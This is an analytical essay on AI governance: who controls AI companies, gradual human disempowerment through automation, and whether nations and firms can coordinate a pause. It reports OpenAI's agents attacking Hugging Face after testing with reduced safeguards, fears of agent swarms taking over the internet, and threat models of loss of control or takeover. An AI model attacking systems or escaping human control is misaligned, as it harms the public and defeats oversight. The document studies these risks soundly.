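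He overstates his case when he claims that all of an AI's internal objectives are programmed in advance, since nobody at OpenAI programmed its agents to attack Hugging Face. His point about responsibility still holds, because he also argues that whoever deploys a system without controls is responsible for its unforeseen behaviour. OpenAI, for example, chose to test those agents with reduced safeguards. Owners can be responsible for a system they don't fully control, so both remedies may be necessary.

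The record on lobbying partly supports Garzón. In 2025, investors and technology executives, including OpenAI's president, backed a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose American politicians who favoured strict AI rules. That July, dozens of European companies asked the EU to delay parts of the AI Act for two years, and the EU later granted a shorter delay for the Act's duties on high-risk systems. But the Commission also had a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. Lobbying also fails in some cases. Many technology companies wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI, but the US Senate rejected such a ban 99 to 1 in July 2025.

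Governments also depend on AI companies as suppliers, which could make them reluctant to regulate. Garzón warns that a country that lets an American firm manage its electricity grid gives that firm a weapon. The Fable 5 suspension partly supports his warning, since foreign customers lost two models overnight, but the American government cut them off, not the owners. In an earlier dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the defence secretary retaliated in a way no ordinary business customer could, by moving to label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued.

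The evidence from enforcement so far is also mixed. The White House accord left the companies' promises unenforceable, and the EU has yet to announce a fine for a general-purpose model. But a single letter took Anthropic's best models offline, so owners do not have the final say. Owners seem to have most control over everyday decisions, such as what to build and whom to sell it to, while the US government can overrule them when it considers national security at stake.

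But the public does not automatically gain control over AI companies when a government does. The Commerce Department imposed the Fable 5 controls by private letter and negotiated their removal out of public view.

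## Can people lose influence over the economy while each AI system obeys its owner?

People can lose influence over the economy even if every AI system does exactly what its owner tells it to, because companies and governments respond to people partly out of need. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could remove these needs. So far there are signs that young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations that AI affects, but nobody has shown that people in general have lost influence over the economy.

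Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the best-known case that people could lose influence over the economy even if each AI system obeys its owner, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies and states have served people fairly well largely because they could not run without human participation. AI that did people's work better or more cheaply would end that dependence, and companies and countries that kept people in those roles anyway would lose out to competitors. Losing influence in the economy, the state or culture would then cause people to lose more of it in the other two.

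Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In *relative* disempowerment, people may grow richer while having less and less influence over the economy. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. They think the loss of influence could be permanent and could even end in human extinction, even if no AI system ever rebels.

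### What a strike is worth

Suppose the dockers at a port threaten to strike for a pay rise that would cost the port £6 million. The port earns £1 million a day, the strike would stop 80 per cent of its work, and the dockers can hold out for ten days. The strike would cost the port £8 million, so its managers should agree to the rise. Ten years later, automated cranes and planning software do most of the work, and the same strike would stop only 20 per cent of it. The strike would then cost the port £2 million, so the managers should refuse the rise.

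The dockers have lost most of their influence over the port, even though the cranes do what the managers want, the dockers still have the right to strike, and their wages may not have changed.

Kulveit and colleagues call strikes, boycotts and votes *explicit* ways of keeping an economy in line with what people want. They think *implicit* alignment matters more. For example, a café must sell coffee that people like to stay open, and its customers can pay because other businesses need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

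Governments also depend on people for taxes, for officials to carry out policies, and for soldiers and police, who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence helped people win political rights and public schools. They contrast such governments with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can give their citizens less attention.

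*Position* (2026), a paper that argues for taxing AI use, predicts the same outcome for states that live on taxes from AI. It claims that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, because many of its citizens live comfortably but can't vote their government out.

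### Votes and shares

Legal power might protect people even if nobody needed their work. After automation they would still have the vote, and some would own the companies. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments try not to anger them. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy.

These examples are encouraging, but neither involves a state that can do without nearly everyone. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and most Norwegians of working age still have jobs and pay taxes. Pensioners have allies among younger voters, who expect to grow old themselves and whose work the state needs. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI could take over much of policing and military work, which would remove the protection people get from soldiers who might disobey orders.

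Owning shares may protect people even less than voting. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) compares humanity with the landowning aristocracy on the eve of the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned nearly all the capital and controlled politics, but they lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, peacefully in many countries.

Millidge argues that landlords missed some of the new fortunes from factories and railways because an investor can't easily buy a share in every new business. Landlords also didn't know how much a factory could earn on a given site, so they couldn't set rents high enough to capture all the gains.

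Even small losses add up. If the original owners' share of the economy shrank by 1 per cent in each round of investment, it would halve in 69 rounds. If it shrank by 10 per cent a round, it would fall by more than half in seven. Faster growth would shorten the rounds, so the share would shrink sooner.

The analogy is imperfect because the industrialists who overtook the aristocrats were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to hold wealth and reinvest it for themselves, which the law does not currently allow. Even the A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose would have human owners. Millidge sees little commercial reason to build fully independent agents and wants to prevent anyone from building them. He also expects people's political power to outlast their economic power, and thinks people may live far better than they do today throughout this shift.

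Another of his points applies even without independent agents. Shareholders already have little practical control over managers, who know the business better and care about it more. They would have even less if AI ran the business faster than they could follow. An AI system that perfectly obeys a company's chief executive gives no influence to a nurse who owns some of the company's shares through her pension fund.

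Some people would not consider this loss of influence bad. In a reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a peaceful, gradual handover is much less troubling if AI agents deserve control over the future as human children do. This argument does not address whether people will lose influence.

### Work that AI leaves to people

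Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI is different because it may eventually do nearly all mental work, including whatever new tasks appear.

Even then, people might keep their jobs through *comparative advantage*, as the economics writer Noah Smith has argued. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either drug research worth £500 or ten sets of accounts, while a person needs an hour to prepare one set. The AI is ten times faster at accounts, but each set it prepares uses computing time that could have produced £50 of research. A company therefore gains by hiring a person to prepare the accounts for less than £50 a set.

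This works only while computing is scarce. If computing were so plentiful that another hour of it added only £5 worth of research, the company would pay a person no more than 50p to do the accounts. Smith notes an exception to his argument if people can turn energy into more computing, because it might then be profitable to divert energy that humans need to live.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to test the hope that people and AI will keep needing each other. Mutualism is biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. In the model, people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources, and the AI acts as if it had goals of its own. Its independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its output it could still produce without people. Before AI, people had all the resources. AI makes those resources more productive,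 so people now need only a share *h* to be as well off as before. In Mohseni's formula, *h* is a tenth if resources become ten times as productive.

If the AI places no value on people's welfare, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

*θ* < 1 − *h*

When *h* is a tenth, the AI therefore has reason to give people a tenth of the resources only if it would lose more than a tenth of its output without them. Whether this condition holds depends on how well the AI can manage alone, not on how capable it is.

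People may end up worse off even while the AI depends on their work. If they need 10 per cent of the resources to be as well off as before, but 5 per cent is enough to keep them working, an AI with a very strong bargaining position might give them little more than 5 per cent.

This is also Mohseni's answer to Smith. Comparative advantage means people add something to the AI's output, but what they add has to be worth more than the share they need. They must also offer something the AI can't get from other people. If several identical groups of workers compete, they bid the price of their help down until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled something indispensable, such as the supply of chips, could keep its influence long after everyone else lost theirs.

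Once the AI needs nobody (*θ* = 1) and people can't impose any cost on it, they stay as well off as before only if the AI gives enough weight to their welfare. Mohseni calls this weight *α* and lets it run from 0 to 1. If the AI's capability *κ* is the amount of its own goal it can achieve with all the resources, leaving people their share costs it *κh*. The weight must then be at least

*α* = *κh* / (*κh* + 0.63)

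where 0.63 is people's welfare before AI on the model's scale. With *h* at a tenth, the required weight is 0.61 when *κ* is 10 and 0.99 when *κ* is 1,000. The exact numbers depend on the units, but the required weight approaches 1 as the AI becomes more capable.

Mohseni assumes much of what makes this result alarming, rather than deriving it from the model. The assumptions are that a more capable AI needs people less and bargains harder, that people become less able to hurt it, and that they lose more if relations break down. The rise in *α* towards 1 also requires an AI that always wants more resources. If people's use of resources improved as fast as the AI's, *κh* would stay the same and *α* would not have to approach 1. And if new tasks for people kept appearing, the AI might never become fully independent.

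The model also treats the AI as a party with its own interests, which an obedient AI would not have. Mohseni replies that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it take its place in the model, and *α* measures how much they care about everyone else. The port's managers are in this position. They need the dockers less than before, so the dockers depend more on the managers' goodwill or on the law.

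### Industries that need no people

Owners who would rather keep their staff may not be able to afford to. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human supervision to lose business to faster rivals. Companies can also copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas training an accountant takes years. And if students expect AI to do accounts, fewer will study accountancy, giving employers even more reason to buy the AI.

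Taxes can give employers a further reason to replace people with AI. Suppose an employee costs £40,000 a year, of which £12,000 goes in taxes and social contributions, and an AI system does the same work for £35,000. The employer saves £5,000 by switching, although the employee would have done the work for the £28,000 she receives. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum". That is less true now that the EU can enforce its AI Act, but few countries tax an AI system's work as they tax a person's.

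Each of these employers is acting reasonably. Chin and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as a build-up of many local, often rational decisions to delegate. Sharma and colleagues point out that competition could also reward people for handing over their judgement. If employees who let a chatbot decide what matters get more done than those who think for themselves, more and more work will reflect values that nobody fully holds.

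In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Andrew Critch (2024) imagines competition leading to industries that together sustain themselves without people. For example, automated mines might supply automated chip factories, whose chips would run power stations and the mines. These industries would not need people as workers or customers. Pollution, exhausted resources or war could then kill people without anyone having ordered it.

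Critch put the chance of human extinction by this route at 50 per cent. He gave a further 35 per cent chance that people lose control of one of the first AI systems as capable as humans and die out as a result. He expected most of the gradual handover to happen in the 2030s. These are personal estimates, and he gives no calculation to support them.

Critch has to explain why human owners would let this happen. He expects between 1 and 10 per cent of people to accept the replacement of humanity, and to gain power as the economy shifts towards machines. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because it would obey these people too. But his only evidence is his impression from talking to hundreds of AI developers, who are not typical of humanity. Competition seems a better explanation, since it could push owners towards the same outcome even if they all wanted people to survive.

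Critch wants to protect industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. In the comments on *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, a reader asked how these industries could stay protected without economic, political or military power. Critch answered that they could not, and that people must keep some power over the economy. So his remedy might preserve people's influence, but it could not restore it after they had lost it.

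Another commenter thought obedient AI might prevent the whole process. People who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power, so they only need to agree that the danger is real and on what to do about it. AI could help them do both faster, and a gradual process would give them years to use it.

This is a good reply to Critch's scenario, because that scenario ends in something almost everyone would want to avoid. It works less well against relative disempowerment, because people who are getting richer may not feel that anything is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that the more a safeguard costs, the more companies will try to get around it, and that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't. Good advice doesn't remove these incentives, though it might help governments agree to act together.

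Mohseni adds a reason to settle terms early. A party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep honouring today's terms once it no longer has to. People would get a better deal while they could still stop the transition than after AI had nearly replaced them.

### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies can influence the governments expected to restrain them, and the voters expected to restrain those governments. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to shape laws and public attitudes. A company that had replaced its workers with AI could likewise spend some of the savings on lobbying against limits on automation.

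Remedies can also shift the problem from the economy to government. If AI took most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People could then buy what they needed, but they would depend on the government for their income, and the government would depend much less on them for tax revenue. They also couldn't move to another country as easily as workers who lose their jobs can look for another employer.

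Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to weaken people's resistance as well. Ideas used to need people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, select and even read text could keep such an idea spreading. Their early example of AI helping to spread an idea is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Some models from other companies now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it spread at first because people found it interesting.

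*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and treats culture as the starting point, because culture forms the values people use to govern the economy and the state. The paper also claims that social media feeds have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. The evidence is mixed. Around the 2020 American election, researchers gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and found no significant effect on how polarised they were. But the experiment could not show how politics would change if everyone's feed changed.

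Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves out the people who would resist. They describe many processes that make disempowerment worse but hardly any that would slow it. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it. A "social singularity", in his terms, occurs if people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change its course before it arrives. He also expects countries to diverge, with the EU perhaps better placed than the United States to absorb job losses.

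History supports Jedlička's claim that people will resist, but not that they will succeed. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. Hollywood's writers did better in 2023, when a strike of nearly five months won them limits on the use of AI. But the studios still needed them to write scripts, so their success fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument quite well.

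Jedlička accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts it. His criticism counts against any confident forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline in human influence. It also makes the timing of a revolt important, because a revolt is more likely to work while companies and governments still need the people who take part.

### Wages, taxes and young people's jobs

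If people were already losing influence in this way, one might expect workers' share of national income to fall. Kulveit and colleagues put that share at about 60 per cent in the United States and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers only businesses outside farming, fell from over 60 per cent in 2000 to about 54 per cent in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But most of that fall came before 2015, when companies had no useful language models, so AI can't be the main cause.

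US federal revenue shows little sign of a rentier state. In the 2024 financial year, about 49 per cent of it came from personal income tax, 35 per cent from payroll taxes and 11 per cent from corporation tax. Some of the income tax falls on investments, but most federal revenue still comes from people's work. If AI companies' profits replaced much of people's income from work, the corporate share should rise, unless the companies avoided the tax.

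If AI is affecting workers, the effect is clearest among the young. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers, and Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

These findings are compatible. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop or go back to university. Either choice lowers the number of young programmers without adding to the unemployment figures.

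Remote work may also explain some of the gap, because many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. Employers may hire fewer beginners if they find it hard to train them remotely, with or without AI. Comparing occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how much people work from home could help separate the two explanations. If young workers had fared just as badly in occupations where everyone comes into the office, AI would be the more likely cause.

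Labour's share of income measures who gets the money, not who has control. The dockers lost most of their influence before their wages changed. Workers can also keep the vote and strong unions while their share of income falls.

The tax figures come closer to measuring control, because they show how far a government depends on people's work. They don't measure whether it also depends on people's obedience, as it does when it needs soldiers. Employment among young workers measures access to jobs. An early fall wouldn't by itself show that anyone has lost control, but it could matter later if it left too few experienced people to check what AI does.

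### Better measures of influence

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to measure AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. They also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision and how much popular culture people still create. Unsupervised spending looks the most practical to track, because companies already keep payment records. Counting decisions is harder, for example when the coffee-machine shop's prices are set automatically.

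They also propose using the complexity of legislation to measure how well people can understand the rules they live under. This would be a poor measure on its own, because most people couldn't understand tax law long before AI. A more informative test would be whether citizens and their representatives can explain a new law without an AI system's help, and whether they can still get it changed.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a shorthand scale for human influence, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The scale doesn't measure how influence is divided among people, so a society in which a few company owners decided everything could score as high as one in which most adults had a say. A low score would mean a permanent loss only if people also had no realistic way to regain influence.

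Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AI depends on people, as well as how capable it is. That would mean measuring how much of the work of making chips, generating power and maintaining data centres still requires people. Someone could do the same for a single port or hospital by estimating how much of its work would stop if the staff walked out. At the port, the fall from 80 to 20 per cent would have warned the dockers years before they called a strike. Running the port for a day without its AI systems would also help. If nobody could do so safely, the managers would know that they, too, were losing control.

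## Can humanity as a whole decide the pace and direction of AI?

No institution can decide how fast AI develops worldwide, and by early December 2026 the governments that could create one had agreed on very little. Several heads of leading AI companies say they want a slower pace, provided their rivals slow down too. Humanity has sometimes managed this kind of joint restraint, but AI has only some of the features that made it possible.

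### What it would mean for humanity to be in control

Chin and colleagues point out that humanity has no authority that can stop a project as a company's board can, no stated objectives and no designed control loop. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating each other, so the researchers describe control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine what kind of future people will live in.

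Their example of success is the ozone layer. Scientists noticed it was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer is slowly recovering. That is a complete control loop, although nobody was in charge of it. Humanity can therefore have some control without a world government, as long as the parties that matter recognise the same problem and act on it together.

Chin and colleagues also mention the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as a case of humanity setting itself a goal. This is a weaker example, because control also requires achieving the goal, and global emissions kept rising after Kyoto.

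By this standard humanity doesn't control the pace of AI, but it never decided the pace of railways, antibiotics or the internet either. People have usually corrected a technology's worst effects afterwards. Leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s and did great harm before Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021, but people never lost the ability to ban it. The case for treating AI differently is that a late correction might be impossible, if by then people could no longer stop the systems or manage without them.

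AI may also influence the goals people set. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's political attitudes in a conservative direction. The change persisted after they switched the feed off. That could explain why the earlier Facebook and Instagram experiment, which only took an algorithmic feed away, found so little effect.

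Treaties and the United Nations are slow. Chin and colleagues think this may be an advantage because it gives people time to check that a new goal suits them. But AI developers do not wait for the result. Governments signed the treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals 13 years after two chemists first warned about them, while Anthropic released three versions of its Fable model between June and November 2026.

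### Why each side keeps racing

Imagine two sides, A and B, which could be companies or countries. Each can pause its AI development or race ahead. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two sides, A and B, must each choose between racing to build AI and pausing. If B pauses, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is a point better whatever B does, and B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Promises don't solve it, because each side gains by breaking its word. A penalty of more than one point for racing would solve it by making pausing the better choice.

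If the winner may lose control of a system built in a hurry, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A now does best by copying B. A joint pause holds without any penalty if each side is confident enough that the other will pause. If A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so A should pause if *p* is more than a half.

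Trust is harder to establish in a larger group. Suppose a single defector would ruin a pause, and a company thinks each of its rivals is 90 per cent likely to keep to it. With five rivals, the chance that all of them do is 59 per cent, so the company should pause. With ten, the chance falls to 35 per cent, so the company should race.

Russell thinks the heads of AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because one who paused alone would lose his business and his investors would fire him. But according to Gardels, Russell says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both want to stop if everyone else does. This fits both tables, since each side prefers a joint pause to a joint race in both. Under the first table, though, the two men would secretly carry on once their rivals had stopped, while under the second they would keep their word. We can't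 tell from their statements which table is right, because someone who planned to cheat would also want his rivals to believe he would stop.

Amodei's position is more qualified than Russell's account of it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first and partly because he expects great benefits. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, the 3 in the top left cell is too high for him, and he wants only a slower race.

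Both tables also treat the race as a single choice, but a real pause would last for months, and each side could respond to the other. In the first table, a side that cheats gains one point a month until its rival notices, after which both race and it loses two a month. Over a year-long pause, a side that cheats from the start gains 1 point and loses 22 if its rival notices after one month, but gains 9 and loses 6 if its rival notices after nine months. Quick detection could therefore keep even selfish rivals to an agreement, at least until shortly before it expired.

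This reasoning fails if a short lead decides everything, because a loser who never catches up can't retaliate later. President Trump appears to think a short lead is decisive. According to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, he said on 20 November, "Whoever wins SI wins." SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI.

Threats could also change the payoffs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that voluntary pauses can't end the race, but that countries can deter each other from trying to dominate through AI. A country that tried would risk sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks on its training runs to strikes on its data centres. That risk would make racing alone much less attractive. But deterrence would require each side to recognise a dangerous project from outside, and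 a mistaken strike could start a war. The paper suggests precautions, such as building data centres far from cities and making them more transparent.

Some of the pressure to race may come from false beliefs. For example, two countries that would both honour a pause will still race if each thinks the other would cheat. Chin and colleagues cite researchers who think the "AI race" may be more rhetoric than reality, and warn that companies selling the technology may exaggerate the threat from rivals.

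### What the companies have offered

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its pledge to unilaterally stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Either table would lead one to expect this, because pausing while others race has the worst payoff. The change also gave rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic, which in the second table makes them more likely to race.

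In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a pause, but didn't ask for a pause itself. In their view, the world has no way to deliberately slow the whole industry. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could help in the situation shown in the second table, where each side pauses only if it expects the other to.

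Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thinks that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

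Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step by itself. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition authorities normally object when rivals agree to hold back their products, whatever the reason.

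Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition, profit and opposition from Trump as obstacles to slowing down, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. In November both companies released new versions of their most capable models.

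Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the "speed limit" that Amodei asked lawmakers to adopt on 30 November. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could use a much more capable model for safety work but not to advance later models. Regulators could extend the wait. The limit would slow the process by which AI speeds up AI research, but let human researchers continue.

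The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). They reasoned that humans may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond their understanding.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giant companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. Amodei would apply the rules only to the leading developers, which partly answers this objection. That limit would also exempt smaller open-weight models, which worry many safety advocates.

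Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It had gone public only 11 days earlier, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). CNBC reported that Anthropic's shares rose 5 per cent on the day it announced the delay. A short delay evidently doesn't have to ruin a company, so the payoff of 0 for pausing alone is too pessimistic for a pause of a few weeks, though it may still be about right for a pause of a year.

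### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Even if every American developer slowed down, Chinese developers could continue. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He has softened a little since the autumn. After meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in November, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

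In September the US and Chinese governments had agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel between them for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would advance the dialogue there. He said its aims included preventing misunderstandings and sharing good ways to test advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

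Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes. VOA points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Trump also announced "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. There is no public sign that the dialogue held a separate session in November.

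None of this limits the pace of commercial AI. The incident channel could give each government better information, but it doesn't commit either to a response. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. Bessent saw no conflict between the military agreement and the race, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He is probably right, which would explain why the leaders agreed so easily. Neither side expects to lose its place in the race by keeping a person in charge of a major military operation, but either might lose it by slowing down.

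Bessent also said China was probably "many years behind" in chips. If so, the United States could slow down for some months and stay ahead. Zvi makes a similar argument, and Amodei agrees that America's advantage leaves room for reasonable precautions. Bessent concludes instead that American companies must keep their lead because their models are the best defence against Chinese ones.

Under a binding deal between the two governments, somebody would control the pace of AI, but it is doubtful that humanity as a whole would. The Toda Peace Institute objects that Amodei's coalition of democracies couldn't act for everyone, and the same objection applies to a pact between two presidents. The institute wants the UN General Assembly to take on checking advanced AI, with a leading role for the countries most exposed to its risks. However, a UN process would achieve little without the two countries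 that have most of the leading developers, and it would probably take longer than a deal between them.

In late November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed the idea. Many governments could sign such a pact, because the principle doesn't specify which humans must have control or what they must be able to do.

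### Four earlier attempts at restraint

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had several advantages. A few dozen companies made the chemicals it restricted, and the largest, DuPont, could earn money from substitutes. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they found emissions of one banned chemical were rising, later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and saw emissions fall again after the authorities there acted.

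The most capable AI models also have few producers, but they have substitutes only for some purposes. Most businesses could manage with the models they already have, and a plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would halt dangerous advances while keeping current, safe uses. But existing models won't be enough for a developer or an army that wants to be ahead of its rivals.

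Limits on nuclear testing depended on what outsiders could detect. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned tests in the air, under water and in space, which other countries could observe from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, which the Soviet Union regarded as a cover for spying. After the ban, they carried out most of their tests underground. A complete ban, drafted in 1996, has never come into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country that openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2025, and instruments around the world now monitor for explosions.

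AI is harder to check because an outsider can easily see a large data centre but can't tell whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues put verification at the centre of their proposed agreement because the United States and China don't trust each other. The think tank IFP recommends that the two countries use their dialogue to prepare ways of checking. Inspections would raise the same problem as in 1963, since an inspector who sees enough to confirm a pause also sees secrets. Inspectors from a rival country could expect less access than the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invited in, and according to Zvi, even those evaluators have had less than they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

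Heritable gene editing, which changes the DNA of embryos and any descendants, offers little private gain. Most couples who might pass on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead, and no country would gain a military advantage from it for decades, if ever. About 70 countries prohibit the practice and scientists widely condemn it, although no worldwide treaty forbids it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

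The case of heritable human genome editing is encouraging because shared norms did much to restrain it. Those norms were sufficient because there was little money to be made by breaking them, but the size of Anthropic's share sale suggests that the financial incentive to develop AI is much stronger. Humanity could also tolerate He Jiankui's violation, which directly affected three children, whereas a single developer that ignored a pause on dangerous AI might do far more damage.

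Greenhouse gases are the discouraging example. Whoever burns a tonne of coal gets all the benefit, while the harm spreads across the world. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60 per cent between 1990 and 2024, despite two major treaties. AI has the same mismatch between private gain and shared risk, but it involves far fewer parties than the billions of people and companies that emit carbon dioxide. An agreement among perhaps a dozen developers and two governments would cover most of today's advanced AI.

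That advantage may not last. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, because governments that control the supply can limit who builds dangerous systems. Unlike with uranium, though, developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a limit that held developers to one-sixteenth of the computing needed for a dangerous model would stop working after four years. Amodei would prefer limits based on what a model can do, according to Diario TI, but he hasn't proposed specific thresholds.
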